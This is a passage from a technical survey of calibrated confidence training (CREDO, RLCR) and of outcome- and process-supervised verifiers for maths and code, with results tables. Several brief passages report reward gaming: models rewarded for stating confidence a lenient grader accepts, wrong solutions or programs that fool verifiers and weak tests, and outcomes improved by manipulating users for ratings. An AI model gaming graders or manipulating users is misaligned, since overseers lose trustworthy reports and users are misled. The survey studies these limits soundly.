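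In the September 2026 preprint *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues argue that the problem comes from sampling the confidence as text. Suppose a model's true chance of being right is 0.7, and it writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Its average report is correct, but each report is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. The model can avoid this increase by always writing the same value in the same situation, but the models they tested also used the same few values in different situations.

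Sampling also makes the training signal noisy. The reward scores a sampled "0.9" but doesn't show whether a slightly lower number would have scored better. If the confidence were a smooth function of the model's weights, training could calculate directly which way to change it and by how much.

Their method, CREDO, makes this calculation possible by adding two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At the end of a response, software reads the model's probabilities for the two tokens and computes

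c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

If the high token's logit is greater by 1, c is about 0.73. Like P(True), c is a probability read from the model's output, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. But c is trained along with the model's reasoning, unlike the P(True) of 2022. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the answers, while a separate squared-error loss moves c towards a target.

That target is halfway between the response's own result and the success rate of the eight responses to the same question. Averaging makes the target less noisy but pulls c towards the question's overall success rate. Fan and colleagues' formula gives a best c of about 0.64 under this loss when a particular response is 90% likely to be right and the model solves the question 30% of the time. So CREDO gives up some of the accuracy of an exact proper scoring rule for steadier training.

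CREDO gives more weight to surprising results, such as a wrong answer given with high confidence, when it updates the model's reasoning. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either maths or code and averaged the results of three training runs.

| Training and test | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, CREDO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, tested on maths | 68.2% | 75.2% | 0.159 | 0.103 |
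| Code, tested on code | 55.3% | 60.0% | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Code, tested on maths | 51.5% | 56.0% | 0.170 | 0.117 |
| Maths, tested on code | 50.2% | 50.4% | 0.228 | 0.138 |

CREDO also ranked answers better than RLCR on the subject it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.83 on maths and 0.85 against 0.82 on code. The difference in calibration error on code is within the variation between runs. RLCR was less accurate here than training for correctness alone, which reached 70.6% on maths and 58.1% on code, so the RLCR reward can reduce accuracy in practice.

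The finer scale is useful for abstention because it gives a developer more places to set the confidence threshold below which the model doesn't answer. On maths, RLCR used only 15 distinct confidence values, while CREDO used 372. When only the more confident half of each method's answers was kept, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR.

Fan and colleagues derived a finer confidence score from RLCR, which was trained in the usual way, by averaging over the digits it could have written. This raised AUROC on maths to 0.85 but did not improve calibration error. Training the two tokens through the reward alone, without the direct loss, gave a calibration error of 0.26 in a single run.

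A simpler method came close to CREDO on maths. The researchers trained a model for correctness alone and fitted a separate output layer to predict whether each answer was right, much as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). In a single run on maths, this method had a calibration error of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.094 and 0.93 for CREDO and 0.167 and 0.84 for RLCR. CREDO's advantage was larger on code, where its calibration error was 0.052, against 0.125 for the separate layer. Much of CREDO's gain in accuracy came from the extra weight on surprising results. Without it, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on maths and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code.

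### Other ways to shape the reward

A developer may care more about overconfidence than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed rewards that penalize one more than the other while keeping honest reporting optimal. A perfectly trained model would state its true probability of being correct under any of these rewards, but real training is imperfect, and the choice of reward affects the direction of the remaining errors. Across three small models, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models. One combination of model and dataset was an exception, probably because many responses had an invalid format.

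Lee and Lee (2026), in the October preprint *RL-ARC*, ask the model to state its confidence in the answer and, separately, its confidence in the reasoning. They add a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the two when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Compared with RLCR, training Qwen3-8B on maths this way raised AUROC on similar problems from 0.76 to 0.83, lowered calibration error on other subjects from 0.22 to 0.17, and slightly improved accuracy.

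The labels in this method record only whether the final answer was right, so the model is not trained to judge individual reasoning steps when it gives the second number. The extra penalty also pushes the stated confidence below p, the true probability that the answer is right. If both penalties have weight λ, the expected reward is highest when the confidence in the answer is p / (1 + λp(1 − p)), which is about 0.63 for p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this downward bias, which helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

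Other methods train answers and confidence separately. ReDoubt first trains a model for correctness and then trains only its confidence, while DCPO rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, without CalibSFT, DCPO had the lowest calibration error of five methods on maths (0.12) but one of the highest on general questions (0.32). ReDoubt did worse on maths (0.17) and better on general questions (0.24). The ranking of reward designs on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on other kinds of questions.

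### How far the trained calibration transfers

Three groups measured RLCR on subjects outside its training data. Their tests differ, so the before and after figures in each row of the table are best compared with each other, not with those in other rows.

| Study, model and training data | ECE elsewhere, untrained | ECE elsewhere, RLCR | AUROC elsewhere, untrained | AUROC elsewhere, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
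| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Calibration error fell by at least a third in every case, but an error of 0.2 or 0.3 is still large. Ranking improved much less, with AUROC rising by less than 0.04 in three of the five cases. A lower general level of confidence seems to carry over most reliably, and it reduces overconfidence on any subject. The ability to tell which answers are wrong carries over less well, and a system needs that ability to decide which answers to release.

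Transfer between maths and code looks better. A CREDO model trained only on code had an AUROC of 0.86 on maths, although its calibration error was slightly higher than the maths-trained model's. Both subjects require careful multi-step reasoning, whereas a trivia question mostly tests whether the model has memorized a fact. Probes also transferred best between tasks that call for similar skills. All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether much larger models would transfer better.

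Every method in this section needs answers marked right or wrong during training. RLCR marked HotpotQA answers by exact text match with reference answers. CREDO used 9,500 problems in each subject, with a program that compared mathematical answers or ran code against tests. After training, the model can state its confidence on a new question without a reference answer, but checking whether that confidence is still calibrated on a new subject requires more marked answers.

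Training a model to state calibrated confidence also depends on accurate grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in maths. A model rewarded by such a grader learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, so it would be well rewarded for stating high confidence in a long wrong answer that the grader accepts.

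## Verifiers trained on final answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model, called a verifier, to judge its solutions. Cobbe and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2021, and their method became the standard way to train verifiers for reasoning problems. Their verifier is outcome-supervised, meaning its training labels record only whether each solution reached the right final answer.

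### The training procedure

The group started with GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems with worked solutions written by people. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a GPT-3 model on the written solutions for two epochs, or passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator. Label a solution right if its final answer matches the reference answer, and wrong otherwise.
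3. Train a separate model, the verifier, for one epoch on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. It learns to predict the probability that a given solution to a given problem is right.
4. For each new problem, sample 100 solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

Labelling by final answer makes some labels misleading, since a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps.

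The generator is trained only briefly, to keep its solutions varied for the verifier. Longer training kept improving the generator's single-guess accuracy, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, as the model became overconfident and its samples less varied.

The verifier is a language model, and it worked slightly better when it started as a copy of the generator. Its score comes from the logit of one reserved token, adjusted by two learned numbers. Training minimizes the squared difference between the score and the label, the same quantity used in the Brier score. The verifier also keeps learning to predict the text of solutions, which improved its judgments.

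### Scoring after every token

The verifier scores a solution after every token, and training compares all the scores with the same final label. A score partway through therefore estimates the chance that a solution beginning this way will end in the right answer. In one example from the study, the score started to fall as a solution went wrong, and the verifier rejected the solution after it gave someone's spending as $64 instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = $88.

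Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with a verifier that gives a single score at the end. Scoring every token is harder, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, but it eventually did better. The single-score verifier soon began to overfit, fitting its training problems in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

All 100 solutions to a training problem have the same reference answer, so a verifier can do well in training by memorizing that answer and checking whether each solution ends with it. Memorized answers are useless on a new problem. The researchers suggested that training the verifier to score every token pushes it to judge the reasoning as well, since it has to make predictions before the final answer appears.

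A further experiment supports the view that the two verifiers differed mainly in how much they overfit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a common way to reduce overfitting. With 20% dropout, the single-score verifier reached about the same accuracy as the one that scored every token.

### A gain equal to a 30-fold larger model

With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier solved slightly more test problems than a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the written solutions. The researchers described the gain from adding the verifier as roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. Extrapolating from their results with written solutions alone, they estimated that a model trained that way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

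The system with the verifier had 100 attempts at each problem and the larger model had one, so the 30-fold figure measures the combined effect of sampling and verification. It does not show how much better the verifier was than a majority vote over the same samples.

With small training sets, using the verifier was no better than taking the generator's single guess. Cobbe and colleagues again attributed this to memorization, because with few problems the verifier learns their answers faster than it learns what good reasoning looks like. The 175-billion-parameter verifier became useful with fewer problems than the smaller one. Sampling more solutions to the same few problems would presumably not help much, since it adds labeled solutions but no new answers.

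### Searching until something fools the verifier

More samples give the verifier more correct solutions to choose from, but also more wrong ones that it might score too highly. In the 2021 tests, the 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined.

Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that scores higher than any right one. The chance that a set contains such a solution is about 10% for 100 samples, 33% for 400 and 96% for 3,200. The benefit of extra samples also shrinks, because a generator that can solve the problem reasonably often will almost certainly produce a right solution in the first few hundred.

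Iyengar (2026), in the Microsoft Research India preprint *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows analytically that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of best-of-N on a question approaches the share of right solutions among those with the very highest scores. A verifier that ranks most solutions well can therefore still fail in a large search if wrong solutions get its highest scores.

The accuracy of choosing the top-scored solution also depends on the task. Iyengar tested Weaver, a published method that combines the scores of many verifiers, on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing the top-scored solution gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 but about 43% on GPQA. Picking at random among the solutions that a single prompted language model had accepted gave 46–49% on GPQA.

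One remedy is to take a majority vote among several high-scoring solutions. With 100 samples, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results from a vote among the top three to five, and with 3,200 samples, from a vote among about the top 30. A wrong solution with a high verifier score then wins only if other high-scoring solutions share its answer.

The same study also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. A larger generator produces more right solutions for any verifier to choose from, so this result alone is weak evidence about how the verifier works. But verification remained very effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. The researchers concluded that verifiers may often rely on coarse cues that separate one generator's right and wrong solutions, without checking the reasoning thoroughly,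 but they did not identify the cues. If so, this would also help explain the decline after 400 samples, because a longer search finds more wrong solutions that happen to have the cues of right ones.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

A system can also use a verifier to accept or reject each solution separately, for example by accepting every score above a threshold. Suppose a share p of the samples is right, and the verifier accepts right samples at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The accepted right samples then make up pt of the total, and the accepted wrong ones, called false positives, make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted samples that are right, called precision, is

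pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table shows the precision of a verifier that accepts 90% of right samples, for two rates of accepting wrong ones.

| Share of samples that are right (p) | Precision if f = 0.1 | Precision if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

When f is 0.1, a solution the verifier accepts is right 90% of the time if the model usually gets half its samples right. With the same verifier, that falls to 50% if the model gets only a tenth of them right. Acceptance is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users most need help deciding what to trust. The verifier is still useful there, because it raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, the same 40-percentage-point gain as on the easier questions.

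When the verifier accepts a solution, the odds that it is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 9 in this example. Halving the false positive rate would double those odds. Accepting every right solution instead of 90% of them would raise the odds by only 11%.

Drawing more samples does not improve precision. Iyengar analysed a system that draws N samples and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample, the chance of returning a right answer is

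(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and only this factor grows with N. With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the system is right 43% of the time with 10 samples and 50% with 100. More samples cannot raise this above 50%, even though 100 samples almost always include a right solution.

Wrongly rejecting correct solutions does more harm when there are few samples. Iyengar examined attempts by a 32-billion-parameter coding agent to fix real software problems. With one attempt per problem, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes when there were no other attempts to choose from. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

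The formula applies to one question at a time, and f can vary greatly between questions. In the running example, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the solutions ending in 96, the right answer, 10% of those ending in 72, and all of those ending in 84, because it misses the flaw in their reasoning. An accepted solution would then be right 31% of the time, hardly better than the 30% for a sample chosen at random.

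### Resampling until the tests pass

The same limit applies to verifiers that need no training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. They had language models write programs for two sets of coding tasks, used each task's original tests as the verifier, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of tests. One program, meant to pick out the positive numbers from a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

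Programs that passed the verifier were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, passing programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time. Extra attempts could not close that gap, because resampling cannot raise a model's accuracy above the verifier's precision, which is the share of passing programs that are correct.

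Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a system should make if wrong programs do harm. They awarded 1 point for returning a right program, deducted a penalty for returning a wrong one, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

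If a task is still unsolved after several attempts, the model probably rarely gets it right, so a program that finally passes is less trustworthy. If a wrong program loses four times as many points as a correct one gains, returning a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The risk that a passing program was wrong grew quickly with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

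Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, was higher for stronger models. On one of the same sets of tasks, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time with an f of 0.015, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with an f of 0.31, tests that accept every right program have a precision of 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

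With scored verifiers, a developer can partly correct for this by moving the acceptance threshold. Iyengar tested 19 trained reward models on wrong MATH-500 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. At a fixed threshold, 16 accepted the stronger model's wrong solutions more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right solutions passed, only 9 did. The reward models had mostly given higher scores to all of the stronger model's solutions, right or wrong, so a threshold chosen for one generator needs rechecking before it is used on another.

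### Verifiers that write out a check

The verifier from 2021 reads a solution and outputs a number. A generative verifier can first write out a check of the solution, which lets it use more computation on difficult ones. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained one at Google DeepMind and compared it with the older kind.

The simplest version works like P(True), with the probability of "Yes" as the score, but it uses a verifier trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. In the fuller version, the verifier writes a step-by-step check of the solution before answering. Because these checks can contain mistakes, the system samples 32 of them and averages their probabilities of "Yes".

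The fuller version needs examples of good checks to learn from. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of GSM8K solutions and kept only those whose verdict matched the label from the final answer. This filter is weak because a guessed verdict has a 50% chance of being right, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution with the right answer while it wrote each check. The verifier was not given the reference solutions in training, but it did much better than one trained on checks written without them.

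In one test problem, Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with a 20% discount if the two are bundled. One solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. The older kind of verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

The researchers chose that example, but the overall results also favoured written checks. With a verifier based on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open model, best-of-N raised Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on these grade-school problems also helped on MATH-500, where using it to choose among 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. It matched the older kind of verifier's accuracy there with 6.4 times fewer solutions. On exam questions in abstract algebra, accuracy was 53.5% with the generative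 verifier and 50% with the older kind, but on elementary maths the two were almost equal, at 91.1% and 90.6%.

The written check accounts for most of the improvement, since the version that only answered "Yes" or "No" did about as well as the older kind of verifier or slightly better. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma, was a worse verifier when the researchers simply prompted it to write 32 checks and took a vote. The method takes a lot of computation, because checking 32 solutions 32 times each means writing 1,024 checks for one question.

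Zhang and colleagues also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, which improved its judgments unless they added too many of these solutions to the training. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) trained one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions, whereas the 2021 study used separate models to prevent overfitting.

### Which mistakes verifiers catch

Later studies examined when written checks find errors, mostly using models that were prompted, but not trained, to verify solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

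The verifiers recognized correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the checks that wrongly rejected a solution contained such a mistake. Both p and t therefore fall as problems get harder, which lowers precision further than the table above suggests.

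The verifiers' success at catching wrong solutions depended mainly on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so f in the formula rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier accepted every right solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds of being right by about 3.1 for the Llama model and by only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weaker models often contained contradictions or other obvious errors, while those from stronger models tended to contain one early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

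A verifier can help a weak generator catch up with a stronger one. On fairly easy maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering solutions through GPT-4o reduced the accuracy gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. But a stronger verifier helped little with strong generators or very hard problems. On hard maths problems, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted right solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

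Asking more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used eight prompted models to judge solutions by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct solutions and 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised both acceptance rates slightly and left accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

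Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and measured how far each verifier's precision exceeded the accuracy of the model it was checking. This gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the verifier came from a different model family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from their own family.

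These results may understate how well trained verifiers work, since Zhang and colleagues found that a small trained verifier could beat a larger prompted one. But their verifier judged solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a much weaker generator than current models. For the 19 trained reward models in Iyengar's comparison, the stronger generator's errors were not clearly harder to separate from correct answers once each generator had its own threshold, although both generators were Llama models from 2024.

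## Verifiers trained on reasoning steps

Labels based only on final answers don't show where a failed solution went wrong, and they mark a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer through a wrong step. A process-supervised verifier learns from labels on individual steps, so it can avoid both problems.

### What a step label records

Suppose a problem asks how many pens Maya has left after she buys 10 boxes of 12 pens and gives 2 boxes away. The right answer is 96. The table shows three solutions that all start by correctly calculating that 10 boxes hold 120 pens.

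| Second step | Final answer | Step labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave away 2 × 12 = 24 pens | 96 | right, right, right | right, right, right |
| She gave away 2 × 12 = 36 pens | 84 | right, wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| She gave away 2 pens from each of 12 boxes, or 24 pens | 96 | right, wrong, wrong | right, right, right |

A step label records whether all the steps so far are right, so every label from the first mistake onward is "wrong". An outcome label is the same after every step. The last solution in the table has a trace error, meaning that a step is wrong but the final answer is right, and only the step labels show it.

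Even perfect verifiers of the two kinds would score the opening step differently. The step is correct, so a process-supervised verifier should give it a score near 1. If only three in ten of the generator's solutions that begin with this step reach 96, an outcome-supervised verifier should give it 0.3. If a better generator continued from that step, only the outcome score would rise.

Choosing among complete solutions requires one score for each. In a 2023 OpenAI study, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the steps were right. The product is the probability that the whole solution is right if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps were right. Another option is to use the lowest step score, on the view that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

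The two rules can rank solutions differently. A solution with ten steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. A solution with three steps that score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.98 has a product of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.80. The shorter solution therefore ranks higher by product, and the longer one by minimum. The choice hardly mattered for Lightman's group, whose system solved 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

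### Step labels on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of verifier in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their generator was a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the written solutions in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Annotators compared the generator's solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake right and the rest wrong.

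Labelling the steps was slow and took skill. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the labels from four who disagreed too often with other annotators. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. To make the most of their budget, the researchers labelled only solutions to problems that a majority vote had got wrong.

Outcome labels needed no annotators, so the outcome-supervised verifier could learn from 96 samples for each of about 7,100 training problems. Because there were so few step labels, the researchers made the process-supervised verifier by training a copy of the outcome-supervised one on them, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

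At test time, the generator produced 96 solutions to each problem. With a verifier, the system chose an answer by weighted vote and returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. With majority voting, it returned a random solution with the winning answer. The trace error rate in the table is the share of returned solutions with at least one wrong step, among those with the right final answer.

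| Method | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Range for trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Outcome-supervised verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Process-supervised verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

Both verifiers did much better than the vote, but step labels added little. The two verifiers differed by about nine of the 1,319 test problems on final answers, and by about two of the 200 solutions per method that people checked for trace errors. Those checks were also uncertain, and the low end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, while the high end counts those in which either did. Raters have more trouble agreeing that a step is wrong when the final answer is right, because there is no wrong result to show that a mistake was made.

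The generator's training affected trace errors more than the choice between the two verifiers did. Uesato and colleagues trained another generator without the written solutions, apart from five examples in its prompt. It repeatedly solved the training problems and learned from whichever of its solutions reached the right answer. With a majority vote, it got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, about as many as the original generator, but its trace error was 19.8%. One of its solutions included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. An outcome-supervised verifier lowered this generator's trace error only to 12.4%.

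### Why outcome labels can teach a verifier to check steps

The outcome-supervised verifier was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched the step labels (85%) more often than the outcome labels (77%). The researchers suggest that checking whether a step is right was easier for the verifier than working out the answer. If so, looking for wrong steps is a good way to predict whether the final answer will be right.

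Part of this result could come from averaging over all the steps. The solution that ends in 84 has no mistake in its first step, so a verifier that gives it a high score there matches the step label but not the outcome label. But the pattern also held at the last step alone. There the two labels differ only when a solution has a trace error, so the verifier must have given low scores to many solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The test used only 162 solutions, but the fall in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% supports the same conclusion.

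The finding may not extend far beyond maths. In a word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so you can infer a lot about the steps from the final answer. Wrong reasoning would be harder to detect this way on a true-or-false question, where it reaches the right answer about half the time. Uesato and colleagues also expect process and outcome to diverge more in tasks where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, such as manipulating users to get higher satisfaction ratings.

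Verifier scores also helped the system decide when to abstain. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions that the process-supervised verifier scored lowest, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 12 of the 14 wrong answers and about 18 of the 86 right ones. The outcome-supervised verifier also cut the error rate by a factor of about five, so this benefit did not depend on step labels. For the generator trained only on final answers, abstaining equally often cut the error rate by a factor of three.

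### 800,000 labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison the following year with a base version of GPT-4 and MATH, a set of competition problems. They collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the DeepMind group had, and published them as PRM800K. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor choice. They could see the problem's final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

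For most of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step, which kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. If a solution is entirely right, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. If a mistake leads to a wrong answer, both indicate that something is wrong, and the step labels also show where.

The researchers also looked for solutions to label that had wrong final answers but high scores from their current verifier, because labels on solutions with obvious mistakes do little to improve a verifier. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each of the solutions they were looking for. They collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the verifier after each one. Because of this selection, only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, selecting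 solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The test of the verifiers used 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the set now known as MATH-500. Majority voting solved 69.6% of the problems. Best-of-N solved 72.4% with the outcome-supervised verifier and 78.2% with the process-supervised one, and this gap widened with more samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised verifier became slightly less accurate as samples were added, much as the 2021 verifier had after about 400, while the process-supervised verifier did not.

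These accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the small reasoning model in Althoubi's 2026 tests did far better on the same problems without voting or a verifier. The comparison between verifiers is still useful because it shows how each method behaves when many of the generator's samples are wrong.

A verifier that scores each step can pick out a right answer that a vote would almost certainly miss. One problem asked for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and only about 0.1% of the generator's solutions, or roughly two of the 1,860, were right. The process-supervised verifier gave the highest score to a right one. The researchers chose this example, and they also published failures. In one failure, the problem gives Alice and Bob identical bags, each with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back,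 and the question asks for the probability that the bags end up the same. The generated solution gave 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it left out one of the two balls of the matching colour that Bob could return, and the verifier did not detect the mistake.

### Separating the labels from the data

The GPT-4 comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised verifier was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions in total as the process-supervised verifier. The process-supervised verifier's solutions were chosen to expose its mistakes.

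Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute. Hiring people to label all the data again would have cost too much, so they used their large process-supervised verifier as the labeller. They trained small verifiers on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels up to the first step that the large verifier judged wrong
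- a single label for the solution, which was right only if the large verifier accepted every step
- a single label based on whether the final answer was right

Step labels produced the best verifier at every training-set size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier came second, and labels from checking the final answer came last. Neither of these two kinds of label shows where a mistake is, so the gap between them probably comes from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the large verifier can reject. The advantage of step labels over the large verifier's whole-solution labels comes from locating the mistake.

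The researchers considered the large verifier's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline because they thought MATH has unusually many right answers reached by wrong reasoning. A developer who has only reference answers would care more about the larger gap. Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment does not show how many human labels would produce the same improvement.

### Testing the verifiers on new exams

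Lightman's group also tested the GPT-4 verifiers on 234 questions from recent AP exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit, and recent AMC10 and AMC12 maths competitions. GPT-4 could not have seen these questions during pretraining. Each method chose among 100 samples per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome-supervised | Process-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
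| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process-supervised verifier did best on all four exams. The outcome-supervised verifier beat the majority vote overall only because of the AMC questions, and it did worse than the vote on all three AP exams. The samples are small, and the process-supervised verifier's lead over the vote on AP Calculus is three questions. Even so, replacing the vote with the outcome-supervised verifier would be risky.

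Step labels did not help with transfer in the DeepMind study. The generator and verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems, then tested on pre-algebra problems from MATH. Choosing answers with the process-supervised verifier or by majority vote gave wrong answers to about 68% of the problems, compared with 65% for the outcome-supervised verifier.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

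The DeepMind study found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between the two verifiers, while the OpenAI study found a gap of nearly six percentage points. The studies differed in several ways.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | grade-school (GSM8K) | competition (MATH) |
| Step labels | 9,856 | about 800,000 |
| Labelled solutions | 1,560 | about 75,000 |
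| Starting point of the process-supervised verifier | the outcome-supervised verifier | a GPT-4 model further trained on maths text |
| Selection | weighted vote over 96 samples | best of 1,860 samples |

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the number of labels. In their small-model experiments, a verifier trained on a few step labels did about as well as one trained on many outcome labels, the comparison the DeepMind group had made. With the same solutions and more step labels, the process-supervised verifier outperformed the outcome-supervised one. Because this advantage appeared in small models, it does not require a model as large as GPT-4.

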